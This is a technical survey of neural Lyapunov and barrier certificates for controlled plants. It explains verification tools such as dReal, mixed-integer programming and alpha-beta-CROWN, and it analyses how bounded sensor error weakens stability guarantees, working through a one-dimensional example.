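# Jointly learned neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates and their validity under measurement noise

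## What a learned certificate claims, and where measurement error enters

Control theory studies how to steer a physical system (the *plant*), such as a drone or a robot arm, by repeatedly measuring its condition and adjusting its inputs. The plant's *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what it does next (for a pendulum, the angle and the angular speed). The *controller* π is the rule that turns a state into an input u. Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers because training can find rules that nobody would write by hand. But there is no built-in proof that the plant will behave as intended, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. One remedy is to train a second function alongside the controller, a *certificate*, whose properties prove that the controlled plant settles at its target or stays out of danger.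 Such proofs usually assume that the controller receives the exact state, but real controllers rely on sensor readings, which are noisy, drift over time, and are sometimes falsified by an attacker.

### The plant and the closed loop

In discrete time the state moves at regular ticks. Write x for the state now and x⁺ for the state one tick later. The plant is a function f with

x⁺ = f(x, u)

and connecting the controller gives the *closed loop*

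x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x).

The input is no longer a free choice, so the present state determines all future states. An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop leaves unchanged. A stabilising controller's target must be an equilibrium, and by convention it is x = 0.

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what matters:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u.

With no control, the state grows by 10% a step, so a start at 0.5 passes 1 on the eighth step. Suppose the controller is u = −kx, where the gain k sets the strength of the correction. The closed loop is then x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x. With k = 2 the state shrinks by 10% a step, with k = 6 it halves each step, and with k = 11 it reaches the target in one step. Above 11, the controller overshoots and the state changes sign every step, and at k = 21 it alternates between x and −x. The controller therefore stabilizes the system for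 gains strictly between 1 and 21.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

For this plant one can read the future off the formula. For a nonlinear plant with a neural controller one can't, and simulating every trajectory would take for ever. A *Lyapunov function* V gets around this. It behaves like an energy, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

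V(0) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the *decay rate*, the fraction by which V is guaranteed to shrink, at least, at each step. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state must approach the target. The method is practical because each condition concerns a single step from a single state, which reduces a claim about infinitely many trajectories to an inequality that can be checked state by state. In the running example, V = |x| works with κ = 1 − |1.1 − 0.1k|, which is 0.1 when k = 2.

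The inequality rarely holds over the whole state space, and engineers rarely trust their model that far. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving such properties by computer, therefore restricts it to the states x in a box B where V(x) is below a level ρ. From each of these states, the next value of V must be at most (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state must also lie in B. The next value of V is then still below ρ, so the state never leaves this set, which is called the *certified region*. The second condition is needed because a discrete-time state can jump out of the box in one step, to where V has not been checked. For the running example, take ρ = 1, so that the certified region is |x| < 1.

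Safety is a different demand. The plant may wander as it likes, provided that it never enters an unsafe set. A *barrier function* h is positive or zero on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side, so that its zero level separates the two. The remaining condition stops trajectories from crossing. In discrete time, adapted to a fixed controller from the definition that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give, it reads

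h(g(x)) ≥ β(h(x)) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where β is a continuous, strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. If h is not negative now, it isn't negative one step later, and so on indefinitely. A simple choice is β(r) = (1 − γ)r with γ at least 0 and below 1, which lets the plant use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin per step. In continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of the state, the condition in the tutorial by Li and colleagues is

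∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The plant may approach the boundary, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as it gets there. Sign conventions differ in the literature. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) makes h negative on the safe side, which reverses all the inequalities.

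Any Lyapunov function V with a certified region also gives a barrier function, h = ρ − V. In the running example, this is h = 1 − |x|. The converse is false. With the gain k = 1, for example, the closed loop is x⁺ = x, so the state never leaves the safe interval but never gets closer to the target.

### Why learn both together

When the closed loop is linear, finding V is routine because a quadratic function works and standard software computes its coefficients. For nonlinear plants, the theory is more than a century old, but Dawson and colleagues say that designing V by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck". The best-known automatic method before neural networks takes V to be a polynomial and uses an optimiser to write each condition as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. It handles only polynomial plants, and the computation it needs grows steeply with the degree of the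 polynomials. The optimisation is also well behaved only when either the controller or the certificate is fixed. For some plants, the method can't work even in principle. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, cite theoretical results on very simple systems that are stable from every starting point but have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Barrier functions are no easier to find. Wang and colleagues give systematic constructions for particular classes of plant and say that no universal formula exists.

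A neural network removes the need to guess the form of V, but it doesn't help if the controller is the problem. Suppose the running example has k = 1.01. The plant is stable, but |x| shrinks by only a tenth of a percent per step, and no choice of V will make the plant converge faster. Raising the gain to 6 increases the decay rate of the same simple V to one half. Something similar presumably happens with large networks. A controller trained only for performance may be stable in a way that only a very complicated V could prove, and a small change to the controller may allow a simple V to prove stability.

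Chang and colleagues learn the controller and V together. They sample states and penalize any where V isn't positive or doesn't fall, and they add a penalty if V isn't zero at the target. Gradient descent then adjusts both to lower the total penalty. Zero penalty on the samples doesn't prove that these conditions hold between them, so a solver searches the whole region for violations. Any it finds go into the sample, and the procedure ends when the solver proves that none are left. The controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation near the target, while V starts from random weights. Dawson and colleagues report that this joint search certified larger regions than either searching for V with the regulator held fixed or using sums of squares. *PolarNet* (2026), which changes only the network design for V, describes simultaneous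 learning as the common scheme in the field.

The result is a proof about one specific pair of networks and one model f. Retraining the controller invalidates the proof until someone checks it again.

### The loop with errors in it

Every formula so far contains π(x), the controller acting on the true state. Control engineers call this state feedback. A *nominal certificate* is one proved under that assumption and for a plant free of noise. It has been the normal case: *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) records that earlier neural Lyapunov work predominantly gave guarantees for state feedback alone. With errors the loop is

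x⁺ = f(x, π(x + e)) + w.

Here e is the *measurement error*, the difference between the state that the controller receives and the true one, and w is a *disturbance*, a push on the plant's true next state. Write ε for the largest possible size of e and δ for the largest possible size of w. The true state x still appears as the first argument of f, because physics carries on from where the plant really is. Only the decision comes from the wrong place. In the running example,

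x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.1k)x − 0.1k·e + w.

The disturbance arrives at full size, whereas the measurement error arrives multiplied by 0.1k, a factor that the designer of the controller chose.

Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization*, an expository paper that predates neural certificates, studies the continuous-time version of this loop (with an actuator error in place of w) and explains when a small e is harmless. If the controller is continuous, π(x + e) is close to π(x), so V changes at nearly the intended rate, and a rate that was safely negative stays negative. This argument fails if the controller is discontinuous. In Sontag's example, the state moves round a circle with the target at the bottom. The controller sends it clockwise from the right half and anticlockwise from the left half, so both directions lead down to the target. But if the state is slightly left of the top and the sensor places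 it slightly to the right, the controller sends it clockwise, towards the top. Repeated errors of this kind can keep the plant near the top indefinitely, even though the controller follows its rule.

Networks built from the usual activation functions are continuous, so they fall on the favourable side of Sontag's distinction. But a continuous network can be so steep that an input error the size of the sensor's changes its output as much as a discontinuity would. A guarantee therefore needs a numerical bound on how close the measured state must be to the true state.

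Measurement error can also enter through a safety filter. Many barrier functions run online as part of such a filter, which changes a proposed input as little as possible so that the barrier inequality holds. The filter evaluates h at the state it receives, so if the reading is wrong, it enforces the inequality at that state instead of the system's true state.

### Four things called noise

Papers in this area claim robustness to "noise" in at least four senses, and a guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the others.

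The error e in the reading may come directly from a sensor or from an *observer*, which estimates the full state from partial measurements, such as an angle without its speed. An observer's error depends on its earlier errors because each estimate builds on the previous one. When the controller uses an observer, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) therefore treats the true state and the estimation error together as one larger state.

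The disturbance w acts on the plant. For example, a gust of wind moves a drone, and the controller then reads the drone's new position correctly. Li and colleagues have a theorem for bounded disturbances in which the controller still acts on the exact state x. One can always restate a measurement error e as a disturbance, equal to f(x, π(x + e)) − f(x, π(x)), but its size depends on the controller, which keeps changing during training.

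If the model is wrong, the proof applies to a different f from the one that governs the plant. Suppose the uncontrolled growth in the running example is really 12% a step, not 10%. The model is then off by 0.02x, which vanishes at the target, whereas a sensor's error generally does not. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses a network to learn the plant's dynamics and tightens the Lyapunov conditions to allow for the network's approximation error. It also penalises a steep V during training, because a steep V turns a small error in the predicted state into a large error in the predicted energy.

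Noise in the training data is the easiest kind of uncertainty to mistake for measurement error, because it comes from sensors. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the recorded rates of change of the state are noisy, so the data fit a set of possible plants, and the method requires stability for all of them. The controller still acts on the exact state in closed loop, so the noise in the recorded data leads only to uncertainty about the model.

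### Bounded, random and adversarial errors

The guarantee also depends on how e is assumed to behave from step to step. A *bounded* error may take any value of size up to ε, in any order, and the guarantee has to hold for every sequence. A *random* error follows a probability distribution, and the guarantee holds with some probability or on average. Independent Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any fixed ε, so a proof for bounded errors covers it only until the first error larger than ε. Conversely, a result that relies on errors averaging out fails for a sensor with a constant bias, even a small one.

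An *adversarial* error is one that an attacker picks to do harm, perhaps knowing the state and the controller. A proof over all errors up to ε already covers an attacker who can't exceed ε, and Wang and colleagues note that a bounded disturbance can be treated as the opponent in a zero-sum game. An attacker who has taken over a sensor may exceed ε, and the guarantee then has to rest on something else, such as other sensors that the attacker doesn't control.

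### What the nominal proof leaves open

The nominal proof assumes e = 0, and part of its claim fails for any nonzero error, however small. When the running example is exactly at its target, x = 0, with no disturbance, the Lyapunov condition requires V to stay at zero. But a controller that reads e moves the state to −0.1k·e, where V is positive. This violates the condition, so the proof no longer guarantees that the state settles exactly at the target.

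Away from the target, part of the guarantee may survive measurement error. Without error, V would fall by a fraction κ, so it still falls if the error adds less than that decrease. The certified region might then still hold its trajectories and bring them close to the target, if not onto it. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) makes the same condition explicit for controllers that work from an observer: the controller's certificate stays valid when the controller tolerates the bounded estimation error. A nominal proof does not establish that tolerance. With k = 1, the running example has a valid barrier function but no tolerance, because the loop with error is x⁺ = x − 0.1e and a state at the edge of the safe interval leaves it the first time a reading places the state further inside than it is. A nominal certificate also leaves open how much error a trained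 pair of networks can tolerate and what sort of evidence can establish this.

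## Exhaustive proofs for controllers that read the exact state

An exhaustive proof covers every state in a region, including unsampled ones. To get one, researchers train a controller and a certificate until a checking program can show that no state in the region violates the certificate's conditions. Proofs that assume exact state readings still matter for noisy sensors, because proofs that allow for measurement errors use the same training loops and checking programs and are subject to the same limits on plant size.

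### Building some of the conditions into the networks

A network with random weights generally meets none of the three Lyapunov conditions (zero at the target, positive elsewhere, falling at every step). Chang and colleagues use an ordinary network for V and rely on training to satisfy all three. Its neurons apply tanh, which is smooth, because the continuous-time form of the third condition contains the gradient of V. A network of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, y) for an input y, has kinks where the gradient does not exist.

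Later papers choose a formula for V that meets the first two conditions whatever the weights are. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* uses

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(cI + RᵀR)x‖₁

where φ is an ordinary network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, c is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. At x = 0 both terms vanish. Anywhere else the first term can't be negative and the second is positive, because the matrix cI + RᵀR sends only the zero vector to zero. That leaves the decrease of V as the only condition to prove.

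The controller gets similar treatment:

π(x) = clamp(φ_π(x) − φ_π(0) + u*, lowest input, highest input).

Here φ_π is another network and u* is the input that holds the plant at its target. Subtracting φ_π(0) makes the controller output u* at the target, so the target is an equilibrium for any weights. The clamp keeps the input within the actuator's limits.

These networks are tiny by machine-learning standards, with eight neurons per layer in the controller. For the six-dimensional drone, V is the quadratic function xᵀ(cI + RᵀR)x rather than a deep network, and its matrix is trained jointly with the controller.

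### Training on counterexamples

Training needs a number that measures how badly the current pair of networks violates the conditions. Chang and colleagues call theirs the *Lyapunov risk*. Write V̇(x) for the rate at which V changes along the closed loop. The risk is then

average over the sampled states x of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)².

The terms penalise, in order, a negative V, a rising V and a V that isn't zero at the target. The controller in that paper was almost always linear, so most of the flexibility was in V.

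Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, which proves nothing. The solver that checks the result rejects the zero function because it searches for states where the candidate V is zero or negative. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, address the problem in the loss. Where positivity isn't built into V, they penalise any V that fails to grow with distance from the target, and they can also ask for a minimum decrease at each step.

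One round on the running example shows how the loop works. V is fixed at |x|, and training can change only the gain k. Training penalizes states where V falls by less than 20% a step, while the check afterwards requires a fall of only 10%. With k = 0.5 the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.05x, so V rises at every state except the target and any search will return a counterexample, say x = 0.8. The penalty there is the next value of V minus the value training permits, 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2. Raising k by 1 lowers the next state by 0.08, so gradient descent raises k until the penalty reaches zero at k = 3. The closed loop is now x⁺ = 0.8x. Every state in the interval |x| < 1 stays there and has a next V of at most 0.9|x|, so the checker finds no counterexample and the loop ends.

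The gap between 20% and 10% is deliberate because V falls by exactly 20% at k = 3, and a checker with finite precision can rarely confirm an inequality that holds with no margin.

In this example, fixing one counterexample fixed every state, because all the states share one gain. In a network, a change that makes V fall at one state can make it rise at another, so the search and the retraining alternate many times, with no guarantee that they will finish.

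Chang and colleagues run a full solver in every round. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* uses a faster search, projected gradient descent, during training and runs the slower checker afterward. The search starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and pushes it back whenever it leaves the box. It can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove there are none, but it is fast enough to produce counterexamples in large batches.

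The loss also needs a term that keeps the certified region large. Otherwise training can satisfy every condition by making V exceed the level ρ almost everywhere, which leaves the region nearly empty. The usual remedy is to pick states that the region should contain and penalise V where it is too high among them.

### What an SMT solver proves

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. Chang and colleagues give the solver dReal the opposite of what they want to prove:

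‖x‖² ≥ r, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0.

Any x in the region that satisfies this formula is a counterexample. If none exists, V is positive and falling at every state in the region, except possibly in a small ball around the target where ‖x‖² is below r.

dReal returns one of two results. "Unsat" means that no real x satisfies the formula, and this is a proof. "δ-sat" means that some x satisfies a slightly weakened version, in which the inequalities may miss by a small tolerance. The δ in this name is the solver's tolerance and has nothing to do with the disturbance bound, so call the tolerance τ. A state that comes back with "δ-sat" may be a real counterexample or only a near miss. Near misses do little harm in training, since they join the sample like any other state and the loss function decides whether they carry a penalty.

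The formula leaves out a ball around the target because the solver can return false counterexamples there. In the running example with k = 3, the solver looks for a state where 0.8|x| − 0.9|x| = −0.1|x| is positive, and no such state exists. But the weakened formula only requires −0.1|x| to exceed −τ, which is true of every state with |x| below 10τ. With τ = 0.001, dReal may keep returning states within 0.01 of the target, however good the controller is. The same happens with any Lyapunov function, because V and its decrease both shrink to zero at the target. Chang and colleagues used r = 0.25 and τ = 0.01 during training, then checked again with a smaller r. For the pendulum, the final r was 0.04, which leaves out a disc of radius 0.2 from a domain of radius 6.

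With the ball left out of the check, "unsat" no longer proves convergence to the target itself. It proves that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target, roughly the smallest level set of V that contains the ball. In discrete time even this takes an extra argument, because the state could jump out of the ball in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who also leave out a neighbourhood, say that such a check can support practical stability but does not establish asymptotic stability. The size of the ball depends on the solver's precision and makes no allowance for sensor error.

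dReal accepts a wide range of nonlinear functions, but its running time climbs steeply. Checking took 0.6 seconds for the two-dimensional pendulum and 458 seconds for a six-dimensional model of a balancing humanoid. For the humanoid and for a six-dimensional ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to keep dReal out of numerical trouble. Those two results are therefore proofs of something a little weaker than the Lyapunov conditions.

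### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of its kink, so a single yes-or-no variable is enough to record which side it is on. This makes ReLU networks suitable for *mixed-integer programming*, which optimises an objective under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Ledesma Martin and Pauli spell out the encoding. Suppose that the input y of a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number m. Its output z then satisfies

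y = z − s,  0 ≤ z ≤ m·a,  0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

If a = 1, s must be zero and the output equals the input. If a = 0, the output is zero and s equals the magnitude of the negative input, so the constraints reproduce the neuron exactly. A neuron whose input can't change sign within the current part of the state space needs no variable a. Each variable removed this way halves the maximum number of combinations, which is 2ⁿ for n undecided neurons.

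The checker divides the region into cells and maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over each one. If the maximum, or an upper bound on it, is negative, V decreases at every state in the cell.

The plant must also be represented with linear constraints. Hongkai Dai and colleagues, who introduced this method for jointly trained controllers in 2021, replaced the plant with a piecewise linear approximation. In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues instead enclosed the true dynamics between two linear functions on each cell. Every next state the real plant can reach satisfies these constraints, so a proof for the enclosure also holds for the plant. But if the two functions are too far apart, the proof can fail even though the controller is stable.

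Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep this checker and change the form of V. Their most successful design, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network whose construction guarantees that it magnifies any difference between two inputs by at least a factor μ and at most a factor ν. V therefore lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, which stops it from being nearly flat in one direction and very steep in another. In five training runs on the pendulum, the average certified area was 132 with the PLNet and 60 with a plain quadratic V. Every PLNet run passed at the first attempt, while an ordinary ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds of training and checking on average. The full procedure took about four minutes per run.

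The second test plant was a vehicle following a circular path. After training, the checker tried to extend the region outwards ring by ring without changing the networks. Here the plain quadratic did better, with an average certified area of 56 against 24 for the PLNet, so a more flexible V doesn't reliably certify a larger area. Tightening the PLNet's bounds could help. On the pendulum, the certified area was 1,511 when ν was twice μ and 232 when ν was 32 times μ, but that comparison used a single random seed. Both plants have only two state variables.

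### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most of the recent work uses the checker α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and carries these through the network. If the resulting bound shows that the condition holds, the box needs no further work. Otherwise, the program uses *branch and bound*, splitting the box into smaller ones, where the linear functions fit more closely, and checking each again.

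A checker that bounds the next V and the present V separately can give loose bounds at first. In the running example with k = 3, the next V is at most 0.8 and the present V is at least 0.5 on the box from 0.5 to 1, so the best upper bound it can give on V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. The true value is negative throughout the box, but this bound doesn't prove it. A box passes only if its upper end is less than 1.125 times its lower end, so covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes at least 40 boxes. Getting down to 0.0001 takes about as many again, and no finite number of boxes reaches the target.

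Linear bounds are much better here because they keep x in the calculation. On positive states, 0.8x − 0.9x is −0.1x, which is never positive, so a single box is enough. But this works only if the box doesn't extend to both sides of the target. For a related reason, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* modifies the splitting rule to encourage cuts at the target, where the decrease of V shrinks to zero. Curved functions such as the sine in the pendulum's dynamics still leave a gap. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier paper's verification left out a small rectangle around the target.

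The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. But halving the width of a box in every direction splits it into four boxes in two dimensions and 64 in six.

### Checking only the states that matter

Before 2024, researchers usually proved that V falls at every state in the box B, then took the largest level set of V that fits inside B as the certified region. This condition is stricter than necessary, because it also covers states in B that lie outside the region and may never converge. It also makes the certified region too small, because the level set can't grow any further once it touches the edge of B at one point.

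*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* replaces both steps with one condition. For every state x in B,

either V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state with V at or above ρ passes automatically, so the checker has to prove the decrease only inside the certified region. Because x⁺ must also be in B, the region no longer has to fit inside a level set that avoids the edges of B. The paper's example has two state variables that both shrink by 10% a step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and B the square from −1 to 1. The older procedure certifies the disc inside the square, with an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. The checker searches for the largest ρ that works by raising or lowering the value and repeating the verification.

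For the "2D quadrotor", a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, training that required V to fall on the whole box failed. The gradient search kept finding counterexamples, and the networks could not be verified. With the new condition, α,β-CROWN verified the trained networks in 1.1 hours. The paper also compares α,β-CROWN with the mixed-integer method of Wu and colleagues on networks produced by their code. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds for a pole balancing on a cart (four state variables), while the mixed-integer method took 448. For a planar aircraft that takes off vertically (PVTOL, six state variables), the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. The mixed-integer method was faster on the two-dimensional pendulum, at 7.8 seconds against 11.3, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up.

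### Errors in earlier verification code

The two PVTOL times are a fair comparison of speed, but neither run certifies the aircraft. Wu and colleagues meant their code to exclude only a small cube around the target, where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value. By mistake, the code checked the smallest coordinate instead of the largest, so it excluded every state with any coordinate below 0.1. In a six-dimensional box from −1 to 1, that is 47% of the volume instead of a millionth. The excluded states also matter most, because any trajectory that converges to the target has to enter that region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* found the mistake but kept the smaller verification region for the timing test. After Wu and colleagues corrected their code, training no longer succeeded on this aircraft.

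Li and colleagues found a different mistake in the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control*. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, so the input at the target isn't zero, but the code forced the controller to output zero there. This meant the target wasn't an equilibrium, so the theorem didn't apply. They found that the target also wasn't an equilibrium for networks that Wang and Fazlyab released with a 2024 method. One of these controllers output 0.37 at a target where the correct input was zero.

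An excluded ball can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose the controller in the running example adds a small constant, making the closed loop x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.01. The state then settles at 0.05 instead of 0. V = |x| fails to fall only between about −0.006 and 0.05, so a check that excludes states with |x| below 0.06 passes. The check correctly proves that the state arrives near the target. A sensor with a constant bias of about −0.033 would produce the same closed loop, because with k = 3 the reading error reaches the state multiplied by −0.3.

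In both cases the checker may have worked correctly. The error was in the plant, controller or region entered as input.

### Training against the checker's own bounds

Counterexample training lowers the violation at individual states, but α,β-CROWN has to bound the violation over boxes of states. A pair of networks can satisfy the condition at every state and still take hours to verify because the bounds are loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* addresses this with a method called CT-BaB, which uses the bound itself as the training loss. Each step in computing the bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it.

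The training data are boxes that together cover the whole region of interest. After each pass, the program splits every box it couldn't verify, cutting in the direction that gives the lowest loss. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million, and by the end of training 95.6% of them passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then started from these boxes and finished the proof in 49 seconds, compared with 144 seconds without them. The proof for the earlier networks took 1.1 hours.

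Training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, which outweighed the time saved in verification, so the total for this plant rose slightly, from 1.24 hours to 1.51. The extra work produced a certified region 16 times as large. CT-BaB also produced a full proof for the PVTOL aircraft after an hour of training and 16 seconds of checking. The corrected code of Wu and colleagues had failed on this aircraft.

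The certified regions are small in high dimensions. The sizes in the paper imply that the region fills 88% of the box for the pendulum with a strong motor, 8% for the cart and pole, and 1% for the 2D quadrotor. The remaining states in each box have no proof of convergence, though some may still converge.

### Larger regions in continuous time

Li and colleagues try to find out which states converge before they prove anything. They rely on a theorem of Zubov, which describes a function W that separates the states that converge from the ones that don't. One version is

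W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, the integral runs over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. If the state settles quickly, the integral is small and W is close to 0. If the state never settles, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. The states with W below 1 are therefore exactly the ones that converge.

In the first stage, training pushes V towards W. Simulating every trajectory to its end would be slow, so the program simulates a short stretch and uses the current V at the last state to estimate the rest. It samples both inside the estimated region and outside it, where V is close to 1. It also enlarges the training box to contain the simulated trajectories that converge. The second stage is the usual counterexample loop.

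The final check covers a band of states where V lies between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂. If V falls throughout the band and no trajectory can leave through the sides of the box, every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ ends up with V below c₁ and stays there. This is better than leaving out a ball, because the state provably can't leave the unchecked set once it enters. In the plants with a full proof, that set filled less than 0.1% of the certified region.

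On two-dimensional plants, α,β-CROWN finished each proof in about four seconds or less, between 30 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal. On the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result. CT-BaB had verified a cart-pole in 2.7 seconds, but in discrete time and for a region about 300 times smaller. Continuous time is harder for α,β-CROWN because the rate of change of V is the gradient of V multiplied by the rate of change of the state, and the linear bounds it uses are loose for products.

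For the six-dimensional 2D quadrotor, the paper reports a region that is on average 150,000 times as large as the previous best, but the evidence for it is a search that found no counterexamples. The only formal result for that plant is that the state can't leave a smaller set (V ≤ 0.2), which took 58 hours to prove. For a twelve-dimensional drone, the evidence comes entirely from simulation.

The paper's ablation shows how much weaker simulation is than a proof. With only the first stage of training, every simulated cart-pole trajectory converged in every run, but none of the runs passed the search for counterexamples, let alone the formal check. The controllers may well have been stable, but the V learned with them didn't prove it.

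### Barrier functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply the same kind of checker to safety. Write the plant as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the input enters linearly. Their formula has two parts. Every unsafe state must have h(x) < 0. Every safe state must either have h(x) < 0 or satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) + max over allowed u of [∇h(x)·g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0.

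The maximum means that at least one permitted input keeps the plant from crossing the boundary too fast. The formula contains no trained controller, so a safety filter or some other rule has to find that input while the plant is running.

The difficulty is again the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of one matrix per layer, and a bound on each factor doesn't directly give a useful linear bound on the product. Vertovec and colleagues use a standard inequality due to McCormick. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) can't be negative, so

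pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀.

The right side is linear in p and q, so applying such bounds layer by layer gives linear bounds on the whole gradient. The program combines these with linear bounds on the plant and subdivides the regions where the resulting bounds are too loose. Earlier branch-and-bound methods for barriers handled only ReLU networks, but this one also handles smooth activation functions. In the paper's experiments, it verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could.

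### Where the sensor reading would enter

None of the state-feedback formulas includes a term for measurement error. Every Lyapunov proof above computes the next state (or the velocity) from f(x, π(x)), so the controller reads the plant's true state x. The barrier formula has no π, but it uses the best input for the true state, which a filter can't choose from a faulty reading. The table lists the largest plants with a full Lyapunov proof for a controller that reads the exact state.

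| Work | Checker | State variables | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | dReal | 2 (6 with relaxed conditions) | 0.6 s for the pendulum |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | mixed-integer programming | 2 | about 4 min for the pendulum, with training |
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | α,β-CROWN | 6 | 1.1 h |
| *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | α,β-CROWN | 6 | 49 s |
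| Li and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, continuous time | 4 | 21 h |

The two papers with six-dimensional proofs also verify controllers that use an observer's state estimate. The formula for these controllers includes an estimation error, but the sensors have no noise.

The checkers don't require this restriction, because branch and bound could treat e as extra inputs and search over every pair of a state and an error up to ε. But if every state variable had its own error, the 2D quadrotor would need a twelve-dimensional search, and the largest exhaustive proof in these papers has eight dimensions. The condition would also have to change, because it fails at the target for any error that moves the plant. A checker that searched over e would correctly report a counterexample there for almost any useful controller.

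## Mathematical analysis of a certificate whose controller reads a wrong state

Away from the target, V still decreases as long as a wrong reading adds less to V than the certified decrease. How much a given error can add depends on the Lipschitz constants of the controller, the plant and V.

### How far a wrong reading can raise V

Suppose the reading is wrong by at most ε. A *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L_π is that constant for the controller, the input to the plant is wrong by at most L_π·ε. If L_u is the constant for the plant's response to its input, the next state is wrong by at most L_u·L_π·ε. And if L_V is the constant for V, the next value of V is wrong by at most L_V·L_u·L_π·ε. Without the error, that value would be at most (1 − κ)V(x), so

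V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Cε,  where C = L_V·L_u·L_π.

This is the *margin bound*. When V(x) is at most ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + Cε, which doesn't exceed ρ as long as

Cε ≤ κρ.

So trajectories can't leave the certified region for any sequence of errors up to κρ/C. Applying the margin bound t times and summing the geometric series gives

V after t steps ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ · (V at the start) + Cε/κ.

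The first term decays to zero, which leaves an ultimate bound of Cε/κ. A disturbance w of size up to δ adds L_V·δ to Cε in each of these formulas. This added term does not include the factors for the plant's input and the controller.

In continuous time the same steps give V̇ ≤ −κV + Cε, where κ is now a rate per unit of time, and V again settles to at most Cε/κ. Ip, Makrygiorgos and Mesbah (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies*, derive an inequality of this form for a neural controller trained against a fixed quadratic V. They apply it to a perturbed starting state rather than a faulty sensor, so the controller reads every later state correctly. Their final theorem subtracts the error term, so its bound gets smaller as the perturbation grows, which can't be right for a robustness guarantee. The inequality itself still covers sensor errors if C includes the controller's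 Lipschitz constant.

### Where the constants have to hold

The reading can lie outside the certified region even when the true state is inside, so L_π has to be valid up to a distance ε beyond the edge. This matters for a network, which may be much steeper just outside the region where it was trained. L_V has to be valid for the states between the intended next state and the actual one.

The actual next state must also stay in the box B, and the condition Cε ≤ κρ doesn't ensure this when the region touches the edge of B. In the earlier example, two state variables both shrink by 10% a step, V = x₁² + x₂², and the certified region is the whole square from −1 to 1. Here κ is 0.19, ρ is 2, and L_V is 2.83, so the level condition allows an error to shift the next state by up to 0.38/2.83 = 0.134. But a state with x₁ = 1 has an intended next value of 0.9, and a shift of more than 0.1 can take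 it out of the square, where nobody has checked V. The shift must therefore be limited to 0.1 in this example.

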